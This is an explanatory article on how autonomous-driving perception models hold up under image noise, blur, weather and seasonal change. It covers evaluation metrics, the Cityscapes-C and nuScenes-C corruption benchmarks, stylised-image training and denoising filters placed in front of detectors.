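# Robustness of autonomous driving perception to image corruption and seasonal change

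## What driving perception does and how its input can change

An autonomous vehicle plans its path using a description of its surroundings that a perception model rebuilds many times a second. A perception model is a trained model that takes in camera images, laser measurements or radar echoes and outputs, for instance, boxes around cars and people or a label for every pixel. Engineers train these models on recorded drives that human annotators have labeled. Most of the recordings are clean data, meaning they are sharp, well lit and made in clear weather. In use, the models must also handle noisy or blurred images, fog, falling snow and seasonal changes in how roads look. This mismatch reduces accuracy, and experiments since the late 2010s have tried to measure by how much.

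### From sensor data to steering

Object detection is the most common perception task, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) calls it a cornerstone of autonomous driving. The model draws a rectangle around each car, pedestrian or cyclist in an image and attaches a class name and a confidence value. Pixel labelling (semantic segmentation) assigns every pixel to a class such as road, sidewalk, vegetation or person, so it also covers surfaces, which can't be boxed as countable objects. 3D detection places boxes in space instead of on the image and gives each box a position in metres, a length, width and height, and a heading.

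*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset recorded with the three main sensors and explains what each contributes to these tasks. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting, which helps a model tell one class from another, but working out distance from an image is hard. Lidar sends out laser pulses and turns their returns into a cloud of 3D points. These are accurate (to about 2 cm on the nuScenes cars) but sparse, and the range is usually limited to between 50 and 150 m. Radar uses radio waves, reaches 200 to 300 m and measures an object's speed through the Doppler effect. Its returns are sparser than lidar's, and it locates objects less precisely. Many systems combine the sensors in one perception model, a technique called sensor fusion, partly because bad conditions do not affect all of them equally.

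*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) rates the influence of weather on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false or failed detection). Fog gets a 4 for cameras and lidar, meaning errors 30% to 50% of the time, and a 0 for radar. Snow gets a 5 for lidar and a 2 for radar. Strong light gets a 5 for cameras and a 0 for radar. These are a survey's summary judgements, so they are better for ranking the sensors than for predicting a particular car's error rate. Radar's lower ratings than lidar's are consistent with how much signal each loses. In heavy rain of 25 mm an hour, a 77 GHz radar signal loses about 10 decibels per kilometre, while a common type of lidar beam loses about 35 in comparably poor visibility.

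Perception is the first stage of the driving software. Tracking software then follows each detected object from frame to frame and predicts where it is heading. A planner picks a path that stays clear of the predicted positions, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the later stages have no information about that pedestrian. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors with different consequences. If a model misses a stop sign, the car may drive straight on. If it mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one that also requires stopping, no harm follows. Most scores in this field measure only how wrong a perception model is, not how dangerous its errors are.

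### How researchers score a perception model

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a car fills a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model returns a rectangle of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. The union is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.67.

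For pixel labelling, the same calculation runs over the whole test set, class by class. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write it as

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly assigns to a class, FP the pixels that it wrongly assigns to it and FN the pixels of that class that it misses. Averaging over classes (19 in the Cityscapes benchmark) gives the mean IoU, or mIoU. Riders count for as much in this average as road does, although they fill far fewer pixels.

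Detection needs one more step, because a detector can miss real objects and also report ones that aren't there. Researchers first set a rule for when a box counts as a match, for example an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is then the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Lowering the confidence a box needs to count raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes. Many image benchmarks also average over ten matching rules, with IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The misplaced rectangle above would pass four of these rules and fail six.

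Overlap can be too harsh a test in 3D. A pedestrian seen from above is perhaps 60 cm across, so a box that is 70 cm off has an IoU of zero even though the model found the person. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and average over the four. The pedestrian box would fail at the first limit and pass at the other three. Caesar and colleagues also publish a combined figure, the nuScenes Detection Score, in which mAP has half the weight and the accuracy of the matched boxes has the rest (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026).

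Datasets have different rules for matching detections to labelled objects, so an average precision (AP) of 30 on one may be better or worse than an AP of 30 on another. Losses within one dataset are easier to interpret. Corruption benchmarks such as the one in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) report them using mPC, the mean performance under corruption, and rPC, which is mPC divided by the score on clean data. All of these metrics are averages, which Abrecht and colleagues consider a weak basis for a safety argument because a standard metric gives distant and nearby cars the same weight, even though the nearby car usually matters more.

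### Distribution shift

Write x for the sensor data and y for the correct description of the scene. Training data come from one joint distribution of x and y, and the data a vehicle meets in use come from another. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The usual way to sort such differences is to ask which part of the distribution has moved, and Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift,

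P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x).

The inputs look different, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. An image of a bus in light fog is unusual for a model trained on clean data, but the correct label is still "bus". The model may still mislabel it, because it learns P(y|x) from the inputs it has seen and has to extrapolate where clean data contain almost no foggy buses.

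Other shifts concern which objects appear. Under label shift, P(y), the frequency of each class, changes while each class keeps its usual look, as when a car trained on quiet suburbs drives past a school at closing time. The simulated dataset *SHIFT* (2022) lets researchers vary the density of vehicles and pedestrians separately from rain, fog, cloud and time of day. A car may also encounter classes for which the model has no label, which *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) calls a semantic shift. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many detection datasets do not include, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

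Studies of bad weather mostly assume covariate shift. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) moves models from fair-weather to adverse-weather images and enforces the assumption by keeping the same 19 classes. The assumption seems right for mild conditions but becomes doubtful in dense fog, where a patch of plain grey that meant "nothing there" in the training images may now hide a car. The same pixels now have a higher probability of being a car, so P(y|x) has changed as well as P(x), and no method can recover the car from that image alone.

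A model can score lower on degraded data because it was not trained for such data or because the data contain less information. To help separate these causes, we can use an experiment in *BDD100K*, in which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images, one taken by day, one at other times, and one a random mix. The detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 AP by day and 23.6 at other times. Training on non-daytime images raised the non-daytime score only to 25.3, and training on the mix raised it to 26.0. Better-suited training data therefore recovered roughly 2 of the 7 points lost. The rest looks like the difficulty of seeing in the dark, at least for that detector and that amount of data.

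### Degraded signal, weather in between, changed scene

Mathematically, all covariate shifts are alike, whatever their cause. For driving, it helps to identify where the change happened along the path from the scene to the computer.

The input to a perception system can change because the sensor records an ordinary scene badly, as happens with sensor noise, motion blur, dead pixels or a badly focused lens. It can also change because of the air between the scene and the sensor, where fog scatters light and snowflakes block it. Both kinds of change are natural corruptions, meaning unintended degradations of the signal, and a benchmark can imitate them by altering a clean image. Finally, the scene itself can change while the sensor works properly and the air is clear. For example, snow may lie on the road, the trees may be bare, and a low sun may cast long shadows. When the time of year causes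 the change, it is called a seasonal shift.

Safety engineers already distinguish sensor faults from environmental interference. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics, and environmental interference to ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. A snow-covered road is not a sensor fault under either standard, because the sensor records it correctly.

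Image corruption and seasonal change require different remedies. A sharp photograph of a snow-covered road on a still, bright morning has no noise or haze for a filter to remove. But the road is white and its lane markings are buried, so the features that a model trained on summer drives learned to detect are no longer visible. In a blurred photograph of the same road in June, those features are present but their edges are smeared. A shorter exposure or a deblurring filter might help with the blur but would not help with the snow, which requires winter training data or another way of locating the lane, such as a stored map.

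Researchers do not always keep these apart. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (2022) puts trees that lose their leaves and fog that adds noise to a scan into one category, "appearance shift". Zhang and colleagues separate "dynamic" snow, in the air, from "static" snow, on the ground, and rate static snow as slightly worse for cameras (3 against 2). The most careful labelling is in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), whose collection of about 504,000 images has separate labels for the weather, the state of the ground and snow on the windshield.

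Real winters combine different kinds of change. A drive through a snowstorm involves a dim and therefore noisy image, flakes in the air, slush on the lens and a white road. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes natural weather shift as entangled with scene content, recording conditions and severity. Low sun is also a mixed case, because it changes the shadows in the scene and washes out the image if it shines into the lens. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), sun height and fog density were the two weather settings that affected detection most.

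Only a controlled test can separate the causes. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) changed one factor at a time in closed-loop tests, in which the model's output steers the vehicle. Driving accuracy fell by about 7% from dry weather to rain, about 10% from summer to fall, 31% from day to night and 85% from fall to spring. The effect of a seasonal change can thus be mild or severe depending on the seasons, and a test that only adds snowflakes to summer photographs would not detect this difference.

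### What the standard training data contain

How unusual winter is for a perception model depends on its training data. Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024), in *Time to Shine*, tabulated the weather in the datasets that researchers use most. Four of them stand out as the usual starting points:

| Dataset | Clear (%) | Fog (%) | Snow (%) | Rain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
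| Cityscapes | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| nuScenes | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| BDD100K | 82.8 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.0 |

The zeros reflect when and where each dataset was recorded. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues (2013, *Vision meets Robotics*) recorded the KITTI raw data around Karlsruhe in daylight on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, and left night, fog and rain for later. Cordts and colleagues filmed Cityscapes over several months of spring, summer and fall, mostly in German cities, and avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought these needed specialised datasets. The nuScenes cars drove in Boston and Singapore. BDD100K is the exception. Its video clips come from tens of thousands of ordinary drivers across the United States.

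In the BDD100K row, the "clear" column probably includes overcast and partly cloudy skies, because the dataset has tags for both and the four shares add up to almost 100. The column also includes night, and about half of the BDD100K videos were recorded after dark, so far less than 82.8% of the material shows clear weather in daylight. The dataset has very little fog. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* counted 13 foggy images in the validation set, and Rothmeier and colleagues left the fog images out of their tests because the fog was so thin. Some weather tags are wrong, so *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had to select the truly rainy images by hand.

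Season can affect a network's score even within a fair-weather dataset. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 Cityscapes images and compared its results across subsets of the test set. City size and location changed the score by less than 1.5 points. The network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points higher on images from cold days. They attribute this to the softer light of cloudy fall days. Colder months can therefore be easier for the network when there is no snow on the ground.

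Dedicated bad-weather datasets are small. *FogDrive* (2026) lists 7,000 frames for CADC, a Canadian snow dataset, and 4,006 images for ACDC, which covers fog, night, rain and snow. By comparison, BDD100K has 100,000 annotated images. The Dense project set out to record bad weather and collected 1.4 million frames, but by Rothmeier and colleagues' count, only 2.3% of them show fog and 1.6% rain. Researchers therefore still use the older fair-weather datasets. For example, *CD-Buffer* (2026), which studies how to adapt detectors to bad weather during use, trains its starting models on KITTI and Cityscapes.

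## Artificial noise, blur and snow in the Cityscapes-C benchmark

Real recordings of bad weather are scarce, so many researchers degrade clean images with software instead. The original labels stay valid because no car or pedestrian moves, and the experimenter controls the severity. The standard form of this test for driving comes from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, which Claudio Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen presented in 2019. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images and named the result Cityscapes-C. Earlier driving studies had mostly looked at one effect at a time, such as simulated raindrops on the windshield.

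### Where noise and blur come from

A camera pixel counts photons while the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random times, so the count varies even when the scene is perfectly steady. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N, as *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a chapter of an online photography textbook, explains. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

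SNR = N / √N = √N.

Shot noise comes from the light itself, so a better sensor can't remove it. With shot noise alone, a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 100, and a dark pixel that collects 100 photons has an SNR of 10. The electronics add read noise, which stays the same regardless of the amount of light. Both kinds of noise do the most harm in dark parts of the image, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

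A longer exposure collects more photons, but it also gives moving objects more time to smear across the sensor. Commonlands' *Motion Blur Photography and Shutter Speed*, a lens supplier's guide, gives the length of the smear as speed × exposure time × magnification. For anything many metres away, the magnification is roughly the focal length divided by the distance. With the focal length f in pixels, this becomes

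blur in pixels = f × v × t / Z,

where v is the sideways speed, t the exposure time and Z the distance. Take a camera with f = 2,000 pixels and a car that crosses 20 m ahead at 15 m/s. An exposure of 10 ms smears the car over 2,000 × 15 × 0.01 / 20 = 15 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide would fill 50 pixels at that distance, so a smear of this length is large enough to matter. Only the sideways part of the motion counts here. An object that comes straight at the camera grows during the exposure instead of sliding across the image.

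Doubling the exposure to 20 ms would raise the SNR by a factor of about 1.4 and double the blur to 30 pixels. A camera designer therefore has to trade noise against blur, and in the dark either choice gives a poor image. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* describes a simulator for this trade-off that models noise, lighting, exposure time and motion blur together. The corruption benchmarks treat noise and blur separately.

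### How the benchmark imitates them

The 15 corruptions come from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and called the result ImageNet-C. There are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four "weather" effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

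The quantity of interest is an average,

corruption robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the probability that a classifier f still gives the right label y after a corruption c has altered the image x, averaged over corruptions. Research on adversarial examples asks instead about the worst small change that an attacker could design for one particular model.

Researchers are not supposed to train on the 15 test corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that training on one type of blur does little to improve robustness to other types, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

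YAMLE, a Python library, contains an adapted copy of their code. For images of ordinary size it has these settings, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Corruption | What the setting controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | photons in a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
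| Impulse noise | share of colour values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Motion blur | spread of the smear, in pixels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Snow | weight of the original image | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For shot noise, the code multiplies each pixel value x by the setting c, draws a random photon count with that mean, and scales back:

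x′ = Poisson(c · x) / c.

A white pixel at severity 1 has an SNR of √60, or about 7.7, which is lower than that of the dark pixel in the example above. At severity 5, its SNR is √3, or about 1.7. Both levels are very noisy for daytime driving images. The simulation is only approximate, because the Poisson rule holds for raw photon counts, while the code applies it to stored pixel values that the camera has already brightened unevenly for viewing.

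For motion blur, the code replaces every pixel with a weighted average along a short line tilted at a random angle:

x′ = k ∗ x,

where k is the list of weights, which are largest at the centre, and ∗ stands for sliding it over the whole image. The line is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 41 at severity 5. (The Tübingen group wrote its own Python version of this step, according to the page for its software on PyPI, so the smear in Cityscapes-C may differ slightly.) Every part of the image gets the same blur. In a real exposure, the car at 20 m would smear over 15 pixels and one at 100 m, moving at the same speed, over only 3.

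The blur lengths are also fixed in pixels, regardless of image size. A 41-pixel line spans 18% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image but only 4% of the height of a 1,024-pixel-high Cityscapes image. If the settings carry over unchanged, severity 5 is a milder blur for a large nearby car in Cityscapes than for the main subject of an ImageNet photograph, but it can still blur a distant pedestrian beyond recognition.

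Snow takes several steps. The code fills a blank layer with random grey values, enlarges it so that single pixels become blobs, and sets everything below a threshold to black, which leaves scattered bright flakes. It then smears the flakes to make them look as if they were falling. Next it whitens the scene underneath with

x′ = a · x + (1 − a) · max(x, 1.5 · g + 0.5),

where g is the grey value of the pixel and a is the weight in the table. A dark car roof with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.32 at severity 1 and 0.47 at severity 5. Finally the code adds the flakes, along with a second copy of them turned upside down. All of this happens between the scene and the camera, so to speak. No snow settles on the road, and the lane markings stay where they were.

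### What the corruptions did to detectors

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the code to images of any size and tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. They trained it on clean Cityscapes images only. Their summary score, the mPC, averages first over severity levels and then over corruptions:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s),

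where P(c, s) is the AP for corruption c at severity s, N_c is 15 and N_s is 5.

Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 AP on the clean images and 12.2 on average over the 75 corrupted versions. Its rPC, the share of the clean score that it kept, was about 33%. Mask R-CNN, a related model that also outlines each object, fell from 37.5 to 11.7.

The average is useful for comparing models under identical conditions. It does not estimate how much perception performance a car would lose over a year of driving, because it gives frosted glass as much weight as Gaussian noise, and severity 5 as much as severity 1.

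The same detector kept 50% of its score on COCO and 60% on PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues say the loss was likely larger on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects. Part of the gap between Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC may come from the scoring, because PASCAL VOC accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while Cityscapes and COCO average the scores at that threshold and stricter ones.

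The COCO comparison covers more models and shows that rPC needs careful interpretation, because it can improve entirely through a better clean score. A detector's backbone is the part that turns the image into features. Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on corrupted ones with a small backbone, and 41.3 and 23.4 with the largest. Its rPC rose from 50% to 57%, but it lost about 18 points in both cases. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest model in the comparison, had an rPC of 65% and also lost about 18 points.

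Improving the later layers, which turn features into boxes, helped robustness even less. Cascade R-CNN had a clean score of 40.4 with the small backbone, 4 points above Faster R-CNN, but its rPC stayed at 50%. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that once corruption has damaged the features, a better final stage can't recover the lost information.

### Why a small change can do more harm than a large one

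On PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that altered the pixels more tended to leave more of the score intact, the opposite of what one might expect. The correlation between rPC and the size of the change, measured as the root mean square error (RMSE) between the clean and the corrupted image, was weak (r = 0.45). A standard index of perceived image quality was little better as a predictor (r = 0.48).

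On a plain grey wall where every pixel has a value of 0.5, the brightness corruption at severity 3 produces twice the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of impulse noise at the same severity. Brightness adds 0.3 to every pixel, so the RMSE is 0.3. Impulse noise replaces 9% of the colour values with 0 or 1, which changes each of them by 0.5, so the RMSE is √(0.09 × 0.5²) = 0.15.

The brightness change leaves the wall smooth because neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, whereas the impulse noise covers it in coloured dots. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels holds 27 colour values, and the chance that the noise has hit at least one of them is 1 − 0.91²⁷, or about 92%. The first layers of a convolutional network compute weighted sums over small patches like this and respond mostly to differences within them. The noise therefore produces strong edge responses almost everywhere, and the later layers receive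 these as input.

A network that recognises objects by their surface texture should be especially vulnerable to damage at this scale. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had argued that networks trained on ImageNet do rely on texture more than on shape. To counter it, they made a stylised ImageNet, in which software repaints each photograph in the manner of another picture, so that the shapes survive but the original textures don't. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 classifier trained on both the ordinary and the stylised images. Its mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 69.3%. (This measure compares a network's errors under corruption with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100% by definition.)

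That result fits the texture explanation without settling it. Repainted copies also make the training set more varied, and variety alone might help.

### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues tried the same remedy on detectors. For each training image, they picked a random painting from an online collection and transferred its texture to the street scene. The cars keep their outlines and positions, so the existing box labels still fit. They trained Faster R-CNN on the ordinary images, the stylised ones, or both. The last column of this table gives the score in the thickest fog of a separate test.

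| Training images | Clean Cityscapes (AP) | Cityscapes-C (mPC) | rPC | Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | 18.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 52% | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% | 26.2 |

Training on both clean and stylised images raised the corrupted score by 5 points, or 41%, and barely lowered the clean score. Training on stylised images alone gave the best rPC, but only because the clean score dropped by 8 points, and this detector scored lower on corrupted images than the one trained on both. This supports the benchmark's choice to rank models by mPC.

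Stylising the training images can slightly reduce performance on clean images. On COCO, it lowered the score on clean images by 1.7 points and raised the score on corrupted ones by 2.2. Stylising only the pre-training images raised the corrupted score by just half a point. A detector that reaches 17.2 AP on Cityscapes-C still achieves less than half its score on clean images.

### Checks on rain, snow, night and fog

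To test whether gains on Cityscapes-C carry over to real weather, Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors only on BDD100K images tagged as clear. They then scored the detectors on three sets of 725 images, one each for clear, rainy and snowy conditions. They kept the sets equal in size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows.

The ordinary detector scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. With stylised images added to the training set, it scored 27.7, 28.0 and 24.2. In a separate experiment with detectors trained on daytime images, the ordinary detector's score fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night, and adding stylised images raised the night score to 22.5.

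The remedy that added 5 points on Cityscapes-C also improved results in the harder conditions, but only by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1 at night. Differences of half a point on 725 images could be chance. The rain result is also hard to interpret because, as Michaelis and colleagues acknowledge, the weather in BDD100K is often mild and many of the "rainy" images show a wet road with no rain falling. A loss of only 0.2 points on such images does not show that a detector can cope with heavy rain.

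Their third check used Foggy Cityscapes, in which other researchers had added fog to the clean photographs. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture. Foggy Cityscapes takes distance into account, and the share of an object's light that gets through to the camera is

T = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance in metres and β measures how thick the fog is. At β = 0.005 per metre, 78% of the light from a car 50 m away arrives. At β = 0.02, the thickest of the three settings, only 37% does, and from 100 m just 14%.

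The ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. Combined training gave 32.2, 29.9 and 26.2, so in the thickest fog it recovered 7.5 of the 17.7 points lost. But the fog was added to clear photographs by computer, and the gains were far smaller on images with real weather. These checks are stronger evidence that combined training helps than of how much it helps. Photographs taken in real fog and snow, such as those in ACDC, are a better test of whether artificial corruptions predict performance on the road.

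### Detectors since 2019

Detectors have since improved a great deal on clean images. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from researchers in Mannheim and at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, is the broadest comparison of how detectors handle corrupted images. Its DetecBench half covers 61 detectors, mostly on COCO, so its results apply to everyday photographs and only indirectly to street scenes.

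The researchers summarise each detector by its worst mAP over all corruptions at severity 3, whereas the Tübingen group had used an average. All 61 detectors did very badly by this measure because of a few corruptions. On most corruptions, the scores were reasonable, though clearly below those on clean images. The detectors failed almost completely on some newer corruptions that use the depth of the scene, above all fog and two kinds of motion blur. This is a concern for driving because distance also affects blur in a real exposure, as the blur formula shows.

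Detectors that scored well on clean images also tended to score well on corrupted ones. The choice of backbone mattered more than size. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly, mostly did better than convolutional networks, although one modern convolutional backbone came close. Detector designs that held up fairly well with a large transformer backbone did very poorly with a ResNet-50, which agrees with the Tübingen finding that robustness depends on the features. But scores on corrupted images have risen more slowly over the years than scores on clean ones, and the researchers conclude that robustness needs dedicated work.

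### Corrupted video for driving

Cityscapes-C consists of single images, but a car's camera records continuous video. Aher released *DRIVE-C* in May 2026 to fill this gap. The dataset has 10 clean driving clips of about 4 seconds each, recorded with an action camera behind the windshield on two days in Michigan. Aher applied 12 corruptions at five severity levels to each clip, producing 600 corrupted clips that match the originals frame by frame.

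The list of corruptions is closer to what goes wrong with a car's camera. It includes glare, overexposure, underexposure and dirt or water on the lens, and the motion blur follows the direction of travel. The exposure trade-off is also tight in Aher's clean night clips, which had a typical shutter time of 1/40 s. At that shutter time, the crossing car in the earlier example would smear over 37 pixels.

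The clips have no bounding boxes, so they cannot be used directly to compute AP. They are mainly meant to help a vehicle detect that its camera is failing. Each clip has a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1. Aher computes this value only from the type and severity of the corruption, so it does not measure how many pedestrians a detector would miss.

Even so, a first model that estimated this value from the video did poorly, with a correlation of only 0.34 between its estimates and the true values. The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but it was only 0.12 for defocus blur and −0.16 for sensor noise, the corruption a car would most need to recognise if it had to choose a filter.

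### Cleaning the image before detection

The remedies so far change how engineers train the detector. Filtering the images first could leave the detector unchanged. Hasegawa and Katano (2026), in *PERSTAT*, tested a filter that needs no training. They had in mind noise that starts suddenly, such as when a car enters a tunnel and the camera amplifies a weak signal.

The method keeps the latest 13 frames and measures how much fine detail each region contains. Road texture was there a moment ago, so any extra detail in the new frame is probably noise:

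noise variance ≈ median over regions of (detail now − average detail in the clean past frames).

The method then repairs pixels hit by impulse noise. Usually only one or two of a pixel's three colour values are wrong, and the method estimates the correct values from the intact ones and nearby colours. The last step smooths the picture, using the estimated noise to limit the amount of smoothing.

Hasegawa and Katano compared PERSTAT with 16 alternatives under five noise types at three strengths, measuring in decibels how close each output came to the clean image. PERSTAT stayed within 8.2 dB of the best method in every condition, while each alternative fell at least 10.5 dB behind in at least one. Using clean past frames, the main idea of the method, made results under noise 0.45 dB worse on average.

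A more important experiment for driving put the filters in front of a standard Faster R-CNN, without retraining it, and tested it on 539 KITTI frames with severity 3 noise. An mAP of 100 means that the detector finds exactly what it finds on the clean frames. Without a filter, it scored 27.4 under impulse noise and 32.6 under Gaussian noise, a drop of more than two thirds in both cases.

PERSTAT raised the score under impulse noise to 94.4. A simple median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and takes 4 ms, reached 72.6. No learned denoiser scored above 47.2. Under Gaussian noise, however, the best learned method, Shift-Net, scored 56.4, while PERSTAT scored 28.4, slightly worse than no filter.

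PERSTAT raised the share of nearby objects that the detector missed, a dangerous kind of error, from 26% without a filter to 40%, even though the filtered image was much closer to the clean one in decibels. Hasegawa and Katano suspect that the smoothing step erases small objects along with the noise. Choosing a filter by how its images look could therefore make a car less safe. PERSTAT is also too slow for now, because it takes 319 to 441 ms to process a noisy frame and the whole driving system has a budget of about 100 ms.

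## Corrupted cameras and lidar in 3D detection

A 3D detector must recognise a car and estimate its position in metres, so a degraded image can harm it in more ways than it can harm a 2D detector. The nuScenes dataset suits experiments on this because its cars carried six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, so researchers can corrupt the data from one type of sensor, leave the other clean and measure how much a detector's performance drops.

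### Three benchmarks called nuScenes-C

At least three benchmarks use the name nuScenes-C for a corrupted copy of the nuScenes validation set, and their scores are not comparable. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) corrupted both camera images and lidar data, and made KITTI-C and Waymo-C from two other datasets in the same way. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) corrupted only the camera images. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, is for models that build a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupted only the lidar data.

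| | Dong and colleagues | RoboBEV | Robo3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras and lidar | cameras | lidar |
| Corruptions | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| Severity levels | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| What they imitate | weather, sensor noise, motion, deformed objects, misaligned sensors | brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, fewer colours, missing cameras, missing frames | fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, weak echoes from dark vehicles, a lidar with fewer beams |
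| Main scores | mean AP under corruption, relative loss | mCE, mRR | mCE, mRR |

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is another name for rPC, the share of the clean score that a detector keeps, and Dong and colleagues' relative loss is 1 − rPC. RoboBEV computes the mRR from the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean corruption error (mCE) follows the ImageNet-C measure, with a reference detector in place of AlexNet. For each corruption it is

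CE = Σ (1 − NDS of the model) / Σ (1 − NDS of the reference),

where the sums run over the severity levels and NDS runs from 0 to 1. The mCE is the mean over all eight corruptions. The reference gets 100%, and lower is better.

A detector can keep a much smaller share of its clean score than another and still have the same mCE. RoboBEV's reference model, DETR3D, scores 42.2 NDS on clean data and keeps 71% of that under corruption. Sparse4D, a newer model, scores 54.4 and keeps only 55%. Both average 29.9 NDS under corruption, and Sparse4D's mCE is 100%, equal to the reference's. Sparse4D keeps a smaller share only because its clean score is higher.

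Robo3D's fog shows why lidar needs its own simulations. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from an object at distance d weakens to

i′ = i · e^(−2αd),

where i is its strength in clear air and α measures how thick the fog is. At α = 0.02 per metre, 14% of the echo from a car 50 m away gets back, whereas 37% of the car's light would reach a camera. The simulator also calculates the echo from the fog itself. If that echo is stronger, the simulator moves the point off the car and into the fog.

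### From six images to one map

Lift-Splat-Shoot, a 2020 design that many later models build on, turns six camera images into one map. An image network converts each image into a coarse grid of features, which are numbers describing what is visible in each patch. For every patch, the network estimates the probability of each of a range of distances and places a copy of the features at each distance along the line of sight, weighted by that probability. The software then uses each camera's known position and angle to project the copies onto a flat grid around the car, and adds up those that land in the same cell. A typical grid has 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide. A detection head then predicts bounding boxes from the grid.

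The distance estimate is a weak point. If the network misjudges the distance to a car 40 m away by more than 10%, the box will be over 4 m off. That exceeds the loosest matching limit in nuScenes, so the car counts as missed and the box as a false alarm.

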